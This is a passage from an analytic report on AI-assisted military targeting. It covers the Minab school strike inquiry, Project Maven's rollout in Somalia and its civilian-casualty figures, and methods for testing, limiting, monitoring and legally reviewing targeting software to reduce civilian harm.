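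AI therefore probably contributed indirectly. It sped up the handling of a wrong record, and some staff believed it had a safeguard that it lacked. It is unclear how much difference this made, because the order to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day would have put pressure on staff even without AI. In addition, no one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams, which had lost most of their staff, reviewed the site.

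After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, which lends some support to Albergotti's view that software could have found the school. Maven lacked the functions when US forces struck the school.

### The state of the Minab investigation

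By early March 2026, a preliminary US inquiry had found that American forces were probably responsible. On 10 March, a White House spokesperson said the Defense Department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA (2026). The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April.

Little has come out since. In May, Admiral Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress that the inquiry was nearly finished and called it "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The satellite images of a separate wall and entrance seem inconsistent with that description. In a July letter, a group of Democratic senators demanded the complete report by the 20th, along with a public version and a plan to prevent a repeat (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

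The military also skipped a step that it normally takes after a major strike. In the last of the three stages of damage assessment, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency review all the relevant images and intelligence. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review by early July. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it, and that the delay since April reflected failures going back years.

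In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the mission classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council had achieved nothing for human rights. No court has tested the mission's evidence.

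In the Los Angeles Times account of 21 September, officials said the Pentagon's report had been all but complete for several months. It was still secret then, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. In the latest reported step, Iran has begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and its 22 November article relayed a report by Iran's Press TV. A lawsuit might force the disclosure of documents, although governments can often claim immunity or secrecy.

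### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether AI makes wrongful strikes more or less frequent. The closest thing to a comparison over time comes from Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. In an analysis published with The Intercept, Airwars counted the strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before and after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures from that analysis. The deaths per strike and the ratios in the table are calculated from these figures.

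| | Two years before | Two years after | After divided by before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the rise in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect the larger number of strikes, and about 19 reflect the increase in deaths per strike.

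The higher toll per strike may partly be chance. One in seven of the 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of the 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had not changed.

A bigger obstacle is that the rules for US strikes in Somalia changed at almost the same time. Before 2017, strikes there generally had to meet President Obama's near-certainty standard. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of the country an area of active hostilities, where looser rules applied. His administration also let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

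Looser rules alone could have produced the whole pattern. They allow strikes that commanders would previously have rejected, which tend to involve more doubt about who is present. Suppose 64 strikes in the later period were of the old, cautious kind and killed 25 civilians, as before. The other 89 would then have killed 54, or about 0.61 per strike, and the overall average would rise to 0.52 even if Maven had no effect. The software could even have reduced civilian deaths while the new rules increased them by a larger number.

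The looser rules took effect only months before Maven arrived and covered the entire period after it, so there was almost no time when only one of the two changes was in effect. Evidence from elsewhere makes the rules a plausible cause. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes an investigation of 884 air operations that linked civilian casualties to the rules on authorising strikes and on how much civilian harm commanders may accept.

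It is also uncertain how much analysts used the software. The analysts in Somalia whom Manson describes soon stopped using the early algorithms. If they went without them for long, many of the 153 strikes took place without effective help from Maven. According to her book, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers had trained the models on drone video from there.

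On 1 April 2018 a US team attacked a vehicle and then fired again at a "survivor" running away. The survivor was two people, a woman named Luul and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, according to The Intercept, which obtained the investigation file. The next day US Africa Command announced that it had killed "five terrorists" and no civilians. The error looks much like the one in Uruzgan, where people also misread the video. The strike counts towards the "after Maven" total whether or not the software processed that video, so the total may include errors in which AI played no part.

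The death counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page covering the whole campaign, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from the better-supported reports, while US forces had confirmed five. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for four years alone, more than the archived minimum of 91 for the entire campaign, probably because it includes weaker or more recent reports. The comparison between periods can still be useful if Airwars applied the same criteria to both, but the two sides do not agree on the figure of 79.

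Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and he does not claim to have shown that it increased harm. The figures count against confident claims that AI had already made war safer for civilians, but they do not show that AI killed 54 more Somalis.

### The case that AI could reduce misidentification

The best argument for using AI in targeting starts from the mistakes people have made. Larry Lewis, a researcher at CNA, a US research organisation that advises the military, has studied civilian casualties since the war in Afghanistan. He found that a major cause of civilian harm is misidentification, in which forces deliberately attack civilians they have mistaken for fighters. Better identification could prevent these deaths, but more accurate weapons would not, because the weapon already hits the person it was aimed at.

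With his colleague Andrew Ilachinski, Lewis proposed several uses in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022). Software could:

- alert operators when civilians enter the area of a planned strike;
- compare new images of a target with the ones used for planning, and flag changes;
- warn that a tracked person or vehicle may have been confused with another;
- recognise protective symbols, such as a red cross.

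These proposals address problems seen in several of the strikes above. Minab was a case for comparing images, since the wall and the football pitch had been visible for years. An alert about civilians might have drawn attention to the child in the Kabul video. Kabul was also full of white Corollas, and a warning about mistaking one vehicle for another might have made someone ask whether Ahmadi's was the one in the tip.

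Software would not have prevented other failures. In Gaza, no software could have read the charity's logo from a picture that did not show it. Even when software can raise an alert, the alert prevents a death only if someone has the time and authority to stop the attack. At Uruzgan, analysts had already reported possible children, but their report got lost in an argument, and an automatic alert would have become part of the same argument. At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, commanders were already ignoring one set of warnings.

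Lewis's proposals also differ from much of what armed forces have bought, because his software is meant to find reasons not to strike. If it raises a false alarm, staff lose some time or a fighter escapes. If it misses something, they are no worse off than before, provided they still do their own checks. Software that proposes targets can endanger a civilian who would otherwise have gone unnoticed, as may have happened at Barisha. Evidence that Lewis's kind of software works would therefore be little reason to trust software that proposes targets, even when one platform contains both.

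The argument so far shows that there is a problem AI might solve, but not that AI has solved it in the field. Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. Researchers can compare self-driving cars with human drivers because companies and the police record distances and crashes, but the Pentagon rarely discloses even whether AI was involved in a strike.

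### What data would settle it

A fair comparison of strikes with and without AI needs a record of every strike. Each record would show what the software did, such as finding the target, ranking it or checking it for civilians, and which version was in use. It would also give the type of target, the rules in force, the sensors and the time available, so that researchers could compare similar strikes. The military would have to record these details at the time because, as al-Qaim shows, it may not be able to reconstruct them later.

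Evidence of each strike's outcome has to come from someone other than the unit that attacked. Investigators would need to establish who died, through visits, witnesses, hospital records or local reporting, and to separate people whom the attackers misidentified from bystanders at a lawful target. AI that improves identification should reduce deaths in the first group but may not change the number in the second. Investigators would also need records of the proposed strikes that staff rejected, because casualty records don't include wrongful strikes that were prevented.

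The cleanest study design would change one thing at a time. An army could keep its rules constant and introduce a checking program in some commands a few months before others. If the program only adds a warning, the army could even randomly assign target files to the extra check, with every existing check still in place.

Such a study would need many strikes. Suppose 20 per cent of strikes without the software harm civilians. To detect a fall to 10 per cent reliably, researchers would need about 200 comparable strikes with the software and 200 without, nearly twice the number in both Somali periods together. To detect a fall to 15 per cent, they would need about 900 of each. The Iran campaign, with 13,000 targets, was large enough, but the Pentagon has not published what the software did in each strike or an independent count of the dead.

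## Testing a system before use and limiting it during use

Comparing strikes can show how well a system works, but only after people have died. Engineers can look for many of the same errors beforehand, using recorded or staged scenes that involve no attacks. Because a test shows only how the system performs under the conditions tested, a force also needs to limit the system's use to those conditions.

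For many AI components, testers can no longer cover every case that matters, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). A small change in the input can alter the output, and developers often change the system before anyone can apply the last test's results. The guidebook recommends involving testers early and adding formal methods, which are mathematical proofs of how software behaves. Human Rights Watch cautions that these methods are hard to apply to probabilistic systems, which leaves simulations and trials that give only a partial picture. Both can be right, because a proof might establish that the software never passes on a label from infrared video, but it can't establish what a person is doing, such as whether a man with a spade is clearing a drain.

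### Stating what the test must show

"The system identifies fighters" is too vague to test. A usable claim names the people, places, weather and sensors, for example:

- in clear daylight, with one type of camera, at 3 cm per pixel or better;
- in two named farming districts, from March to June;
- the software marks people who appear to be burying something in a road, for an analyst to look at;
- it finds at least 70 per cent of them and wrongly marks at most one in 1,000 other people.

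The claim concerns an act that a camera can record. People with other evidence decide whether the person is taking part in hostilities. The claim does not cover use at dusk, in snow or with a different camera until someone tests the system under those conditions.

A system trained on varied data still needs testing where it will be used. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe how developers can accidentally fit a system to its test site. If they train it on images from many climates, including the tropics, but keep adjusting it after trials in temperate Europe, its performance in the tropics may get worse.

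### Choosing the people in the test

Most civilians are easy to tell from someone laying a bomb because they are not near a hole in the road. If one civilian in 100 does something that looks like laying a bomb, a random sample of 3,000 civilians contains about 30 of these difficult cases. Software that wrongly marks one in 20 of them would still have about a 21 per cent chance of making no error in the test.

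Testers need to seek out civilians who resemble fighters, such as farmers clearing drains, drivers changing a tyre at the roadside and guards carrying rifles. They should report results separately for each group, because a system that wrongly marks 0.5 per cent of people overall as fighters might have an error rate of 0.1 per cent for nine-tenths of the population and 4.1 per cent for the rest.

Testers should also count the civilians whose activity the software labels correctly. If it labels a road crew laying a pipe as people burying something, the label is correct, but an analyst needs to know how often people given that label are civilians.

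The mix of people in a test affects precision, the share of flags that are right, more than it affects the detection rate or the false positive rate. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for testing AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions, requires test strategies to include precision. In the example of 100,000 adults, only 15 per cent of the first system's flags were right, but in a test with equal numbers of targets and other people, 95 per cent would be. A test report should therefore give the detection rate and the false positive rate, then work out the precision for the place where the army will use the system.

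### How many trials are enough

If a system wrongly marks a share *p* of people, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 300 trials, that chance is about 5 per cent. A perfect result in 300 trials therefore shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a test with no errors is three divided by the number of trials. To support a limit of one in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. They need about 4,700 trials if there is one error and about 6,300 if there are two. These numbers apply separately to each combination of conditions. Two kinds of light, two kinds of weather and three kinds of terrain make 12 combinations, which together require 36,000 error-free trials. An army that cannot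 run that many can approve the system for fewer conditions.

The trials must also be independent, but video clips often are not. Ten clips of the same farmer show the same clothes, tools and camera angle, so software that gets one clip right will probably get the others right. The table shows how much evidence 300 error-free clips provide if they come from 30 people, ten clips each. The correlation measures how closely results for the same person agree. The figures are approximate.

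| Correlation between clips of one person | Equivalent number of independent trials | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

A supplier who reports thousands of clips should therefore also report how many people, places and days they came from.

The US manual requires a test set that shares no items with the training data and that testers keep from the developers. The set must include unfamiliar examples as well as familiar ones. Withholding it stops developers from fitting the system to the test, but a system can still pass by luck if they submit enough versions. Suppose they submit 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1 per cent, and testers run 300 fresh trials on each. The chance that at least one version makes no errors is 63 per cent. The report on the version that passed should therefore list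 the ones that failed.

### Where the right answers come from

Every trial needs a correct answer to compare with the software's answer. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists the lack of such answers as one way AI differs from the engineering systems for which safety cases were designed.

In war, the people who could tell testers what a man in drone footage was burying may be dead, in hiding or on the other side. Testers can establish some answers by inspecting the hole or asking the local authority about road repairs, but only where they have safe access. They can also stage scenes with actors, so that they know the right answer, but the actors know that a drone is watching and can only imitate behaviour the testers have thought of. Computer-generated scenes are also limited to behaviour the testers have thought of.

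Wrong labels in the test data can make a bad system look accurate or a good one look inaccurate. Suppose a system flags people as fighters, and testers try it on 3,000 people recorded as civilians, 30 of whom are actually fighters. If it flags 27 of those 30 and no one else, it will appear to have wrongly flagged 0.9 per cent of civilians. The opposite error, recording dead civilians as fighters, is more dangerous because wrong flags then count as correct.

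Labels for acts are easier to test than labels for people's status, which is a strong reason to have software label acts instead. Testers can often find out whether someone buried an object. To test a label such as "member of an armed group", they would need reliable intelligence on thousands of people, and an army with intelligence that good would have less use for the software.

### Testing the people and the software together

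CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of the software alone may not correspond directly to how the system performs in use. The US manual requires testers to evaluate the software together with its users, including whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour.

Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that tests should cover the whole arrangement of model, data, screens, operators, command structure and working pace. They are right about pace in particular, because a team that reviews ten files in a morning may catch errors that it would miss at the Iran campaign's pace of 340 targets a day. A realistic test would give the team that many files, under the same deadlines, with commanders asking for results. It would occupy trained staff and senior officers for days, which makes it the easiest test to cut short.

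The value of a test also depends on what it measures. Shoker and Dorsey describe a Pentagon report on two additions meant to protect civilians, a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant. According to the report, the software cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 per cent in an Army exercise. Nobody has independently verified this. Even if it is true, it does not show that the information became more accurate, because a faster check of a school's location, for example, may also be less thorough.

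### Testing whether the software recognises protected emblems

Most of the tests so far check whether the software mistakes civilians for targets. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, written after the Minab strike, proposes that the Pentagon add pass/fail tests of whether targeting software recognises protected emblems (the red cross, red crescent and red crystal). The software would fail if it recommended a strike when an emblem was present. Before a system goes into use, regional commanders would also have to certify that testers had validated it for local aid organisations and civilian conditions.

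The article gives a good reason to expect errors here. Aid workers travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk regularly to armed groups. Software trained mainly on combat footage could mistake this for military activity. The article also suggests that software may have matched the water containers in Kabul to a car-bomb pattern. That is speculation, but the proposal does not depend on it.

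The dangerous error in this test is a missed emblem. By the same arithmetic, a system that finds the emblem in all 300 independent scenes could still miss almost one in 100. Testers would need separate results for infrared and night video, because the markings at the Kunduz hospital and on World Central Kitchen's cars did not show up in such video. Users must therefore never treat the absence of an emblem as evidence against someone.

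Recognising emblems also solves only part of the problem. Many aid organisations use their own logos, and software would have to be trained on each one. Fighters may misuse an emblem, although the law forbids it, or tamper with the training data. Blocking a recommendation in such a case may let a lawful target escape, at least until someone looks more closely. This drawback is modest because the test restricts only what the software recommends.

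### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A system can pass each test separately and still be unsafe. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which security testers look for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither group tests whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously.

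A safety case is a structured argument, supported by such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), British regulators formally introduced the method for the nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers are supposed to keep a safety case up to date until the system goes out of service. Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, propose a similar "assurance case" for military AI. Its main claim is that the system does its job within a defined scope without unacceptable risk.

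The next table sketches a safety case for the software, which may flag people who appear to be burying something but may not classify them as participants in hostilities. The main claim is that, within the limits stated earlier, the software helps analysts find such people without making the force more likely to attack a civilian.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
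| The output describes only a visible act | Inspection of every screen, summary and export | Another program rewrites "burying an object" as "planting a bomb" |
| Wrong marks stay below one in 1,000 | Withheld tests for each district, with civilians who resemble fighters | Most clips show the same few people |
| Analysts know when the software lost someone | Staged crossings in which two people pass under a tree | The warning disappears when staff copy the clip into a target file |
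| No flag can support a strike alone | A software block, and an audit of target files | Staff enter the tip that started the search as a second source |
| The software stops outside its limits | Trials at dusk, in haze and with the wrong camera | Commanders can switch the limits off |

The claim about attacks on civilians is the hardest part of a safety case to support. At Barisha in Syria, the software reportedly detected only a vehicle, but a commander still attacked it. A safety case for software that only flags people must therefore cover what staff do after it flags someone.

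Writing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft with a recently completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. The right-hand column of the table, where the writers must state what would prove them wrong, is a partial remedy. An independent reader with time to look for such evidence would be a better safeguard.

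### When the software should give no answer

Once a system is in use, the simplest safeguard is to have it leave a clip unlabelled if the camera, light or resolution falls outside the tested range. In the earlier example of a chain of detector, tracker and activity label, all three steps were right in 92 per cent of cases on clear days but 49 per cent on hazy ones. If the system gave no answer on hazy days, the share of correct results would rise from 70 to 92 per cent, but half of the video would go back to human analysts. An army that has cut its analysts because it relies on the software would have too few left to review it.

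It is harder to make software withhold a label when it is likely to be wrong, because its confidence score may overstate its accuracy. The US Air Force program that reported 90 per cent confidence was right about 25 per cent of the time, so a rule that suppressed labels below 80 per cent confidence would not have blocked those errors.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the cut-off from measured results. Suppose testers have 999 clips of people carrying something, and they know whether each object is a weapon, a tool or something else. For each clip, they record the probability the software gave to the correct label. To include the correct label at least 95 per cent of the time, they set the cut-off at the level that 950 of the 999 clips reached, say 12 per cent.

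For each new clip, the software then returns every label it gives at least 12 per cent. If it gives "weapon" 55 per cent, "tool" 35 and "other" 10, it returns "weapon or tool", and the system passes nothing on. If it gives "weapon" 93 per cent, it returns only "weapon".

Over many clips, the returned labels will include the correct one at least 95 per cent of the time, however poor the software is, though poor software will return more labels. But the proof assumes that the new clips and the 999 test clips are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same source and could have arrived in any order. This assumption can fail when the season changes, when the enemy changes its methods, or when operators point drones only at people who already look suspicious.

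Even when the assumption holds, the 95 per cent figure is an average over all clips. Suppose the software processes 1,000 clips and leaves out the correct label for 50. If it gave 600 clips two labels and 400 clips one, all 50 errors could be among the 400, and 12.5 per cent of the single labels would be wrong. The errors could also all be in clips of farmers. Testers can set separate cut-offs for different conditions or groups, but they need clips with known answers for each one.

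### Checks on each proposed target

A second source can catch errors that no software setting would reveal. In the example of 100,000 adults, the better system produced 900 correct flags and 495 wrong ones. Suppose an informant confirms 80 per cent of the correct flags and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. That leaves 720 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, so 94 per cent of the confirmed flags are correct. If the informant relies on the same rumours that led the army to watch these people, and therefore confirms half of the wrong flags, the share falls to 74 per cent. The second source has to be of a different kind from the first, and finding one can take days.

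Expiry dates deal with outdated facts, such as the old record of the school building at Minab. Software can date each fact and block a target file if any fact in it is too old. A phone's location might expire after an hour, a person's role in a group after a few weeks, and the use of a building after three months. The date must be when the fact was last observed, since someone may have entered an old fact into the database yesterday.

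The checks take staff time. A force with 10,000 buildings on file and a 90-day limit must recheck about 111 a day. Staff who fall behind may renew the dates without checking the buildings, which makes errors harder to find because the file appears current. A warning is also weaker than a block because commanders can bypass it, as they reportedly did before Minab. If they need to override a block in an emergency, the system can require a name and a reason.

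No-strike lists record hospitals, schools and other places that a force must not attack without further review. Software can compare each target with the list in a fraction of a second, but the check works only if the list reaches the people who need it. According to the US military's investigation, the Kunduz hospital was on such a list in 2015, but the gunship had taken off early without it. A list can also omit a recently opened school, and staff may treat a place's absence from the list as permission to attack it. Nor can a list protect a moving aid convoy unless someone updates the convoy's position.

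### Limits on area, time and type of target

A system tested in two districts until June should not operate outside those districts or after June. Engineers can build in such limits using map coordinates, a calendar and a list of permitted labels. These limits keep people from using an otherwise reliable system in conditions where nobody knows how well it works. Under British defence rules, as summarised by the law firm Burges Salmon, AI should perform reliably within its "operational design domain", the set of conditions it was built for.

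Fighters can cross a district boundary in minutes, so commanders will press for exceptions to limits on where a system may be used. Each exception may be reasonable, but together they can lead to the system being used in conditions it wasn't tested for. Limits on the type of target can also make a system seem safer than it is. For example, a system limited to striking vehicles still endangers the people inside them.

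A daily limit on targets comes up less often in engineering discussions, but it would address the review times described earlier. Human Rights Watch wants states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within what its users can mentally handle. A force could set the limit by testing how many files a team can review before it starts to miss errors.

### Logs, monitoring and the power to stop

A log should allow an investigator to reconstruct what the staff saw. It should include the software version, the threshold in force, the original video, the date of each fact and the parts of the file that the reviewer opened. It should also cover people whom the software did not flag, because the software's error rates cannot be calculated without them. Detailed logs take up storage, would be valuable to an enemy who stole them, and do not show whether the software and the staff were right.

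Monitoring is meant to catch changes in conditions, which engineers call drift. Software can check for changes in its input, such as darker video or smaller figures. But the input can stay the same while its meaning changes, as when civilians start moving house often because of bombing.

The number of flags can even be misleading. In the earlier example, when most of the fighters left, the share of flags that were right fell from 65 to 15 per cent, and the total number of flags fell from 1,395 to about 590. A commander might take the smaller total as a sign that the system had become more selective.

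To detect a rise in the error rate, staff must regularly check a random sample of results against other evidence. Suppose the approved limit is one wrong mark per 1,000 people, and each week an independent team checks the video of 1,000 people who were not burying anything. The army could suspend the system if the team finds four or more wrong marks. At the approved error rate, the team would find that many by chance in about 2 per cent of weeks. If the true rate had risen to five per 1,000, it would find that many in nearly three-quarters of weeks.

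A rule for suspending the system works only if someone has the authority to enforce it during an operation. The person responsible for the pace of strikes has a motive to delay a suspension, so this authority is safer with someone else. Staff also need a way to continue working without the system. Going back to an older version may not help if that version has never been used with the new camera or data feed.

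However, monitoring cannot replace testing. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* argues that the first accidents may be unavoidable, but that forces can greatly reduce their recurrence by reporting, analysing and adapting. Human Rights Watch objects that withdrawing a system that went into use too early is not enough, because people have already served as its test subjects. This objection is sound for any system that influences an attack. A force can avoid part of this problem by first running new software in the background and recording its output without showing it to anyone involved in targeting. The force can then learn how the system performs in the actual theatre without wrong labels endangering anyone.

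### What is required and what has been tried

| Safeguard | Status | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld test data; tests with users | Required by the US manual | Exposes fitting to known data and some user errors; field benefit unproven |
| Emblem tests | Proposed by Just Security | None reported in the proposal |
| Safety case | Long used in the nuclear industry; proposed for US military AI | Long use elsewhere, with serious failures such as Nimrod |
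| Conformal prediction | Established statistical method | Mathematical proof, if its assumptions hold |
| Second source of a different kind | Common intelligence practice | Good in principle; depends on real independence |
| Checks on the age of data | Tried in US targeting software | Warnings reportedly ignored before Minab; newer checks reportedly caught some anomalies |
| No-strike lists | In use by US forces | Fail when the list is incomplete or does not reach the crew |
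| Limits on conditions of use | Part of the British directive | Keep use within tested conditions if staff cannot override them |
| Logs of versions and decisions | US manual requires records of model and data versions; Human Rights Watch wants full traceability | Make errors traceable, but do not prevent the first one |
| Drift detection; ability to disengage | US manual requires testers to support both | Depends on regular checks against other evidence |

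A requirement does not guarantee that every system complies. The cover note to the UK Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) describes the directive as an aiming point, because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. Teams that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. In the United States, the Pentagon's chief of operational testing can approve exceptions for programmes under that office's oversight.

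The US manual is broader than the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which does not cover decision support, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*. But the manual, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI until suitable test procedures mature, so it does not cover language models such as those that US forces used with Maven against Iran. The companies' own tests do not fill this gap. Shoker and Dorsey write that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell cover neither the law of war nor military decision support.

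## Who sets the limits, and who checks after a strike

The US test manual's exclusion of generative AI is one of several gaps. Most binding rules on military AI concern weapons, and a program that proposes a person for attack may not count as a weapon. The table shows how the main rules and negotiations stood in late November 2026.

| Rule or process | What it requires | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision support? |
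|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction and the duty to verify | Attack only lawful targets; do everything feasible to check them | All parties to armed conflicts | Yes, whatever tool they use |
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Legal review of each new weapon, means or method of warfare | States that have ratified the Protocol | Disputed |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Human judgement over the use of force; testing; senior approval of some autonomous weapons | US Defense Department | No |
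| US memorandum NSPM-11 | Rapid adoption of AI, with testing and legal compliance | US defence and intelligence agencies | Yes, but it has no rule on selecting people |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | A draft instrument within two years | Nobody yet | No, as states now define the subject |
| UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI | An exchange of views | Nobody | Yes |

### Legal review of new weapons

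Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out the review itself and does not have to publish the result. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

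Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to review covers software that only advises. Armies have never sent maps, radios or intelligence databases for weapons review, and a list of names harms nobody until someone acts on it. But "means or method" covers more than "weapon". If a program picks out men by age and district, every strike that relies on it uses an unlawful criterion, and a review could stop this before anyone is attacked. This argument is stronger for a system like Lavender than for software that compares fuel loads. A workable rule would be to require review when the software's output can change who is attacked.

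CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that all the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right.

A review could still miss a great deal, because nearly every target-finding program has some lawful use and would pass unless the reviewers attached conditions, such as a specific district, a type of camera and a maximum error rate. They would also have to repeat the review after the developers retrained the model.

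A system's classification can also determine how much legal review it gets. Under a memo that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September, lawyers should finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth reissued the memo in November. The memo covers only defence against drones, but if the Pentagon took the same approach to targeting software, classifying it as "not a weapon" would remove most of the legal review.

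### The American rules on autonomy

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It requires reviewers to ensure that a weapon's design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, who also worked on the aircraft experiments described earlier, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

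A missile that hits a target chosen by a person is at most semi-autonomous under the directive. If software nominates a man as a target and an officer approves the strike after 20 seconds, the directive does not address whether that was enough time.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, ordering an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Public sources do not make clear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text, so an investigator should first establish which version was in force on the day of a strike. The update could change the definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, considers such a change overdue because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

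NSPM-11 applies to all AI that defence and intelligence agencies use, including for decision support. It requires AI to be reliable, controllable and lawful, and it keeps commanders accountable. Its privacy safeguards protect American citizens, but it contains nothing comparable for foreigners whose phones and movements a program scores. It gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

In April the Pentagon approved a revision of US targeting doctrine that foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the text, which Bloomberg reviewed, also suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It warns against over-reliance on AI and holds commanders responsible whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official said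 that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Doctrine about the future does not show how staff work today, and outsiders cannot follow the change closely because the newest public version dates from 2018.

### The offices that check

Internal rules depend on staff with the time and independence to apply them. The Pentagon has reduced two of the offices most important to this work.

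In 2022 Congress wrote into law a centre that advises commanders on civilian harm and spreads lessons from past strikes. The defence department can't lawfully abolish it without Congress, but it can leave posts empty, and the civilian-harm teams had lost most of their staff before the Minab strike. The April doctrine contains more on reducing civilian harm than earlier editions, but written guidance is a poor substitute for staff who check recent satellite images for signs of civilian use, such as a football pitch.

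The second is the office of the director of operational test and evaluation, which independently checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut it to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued that it duplicated work elsewhere in the department. Some duplication is useful in testing because the people who build or buy a system have reasons to want it to pass.

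Congress may weaken that separation further. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a Senate defence bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests. The command would then test systems it also wanted to use. The provision is only in the Senate's version and may not become law.

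The best recent outside check came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In October it reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use. Officials on four said their requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) also reports that the division responsible for teaching the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February.

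Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines are only a memo, so teams are not bound to follow them. GAO recommended that the Pentagon clarify the AI oversight office's duties and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed, although it had told the auditors that it was unlikely to fill the posts.

Members of Congress have mostly responded to Minab by writing letters, and the Pentagon still had not released the investigation report two months after the July deadline senators had set. Individual members can't compel an answer. A committee can issue a subpoena, usually only with the majority's support, and Congress as a whole can make funding conditional on disclosure. For example, it could require the Pentagon to state what part AI played in every strike that may have harmed civilians.

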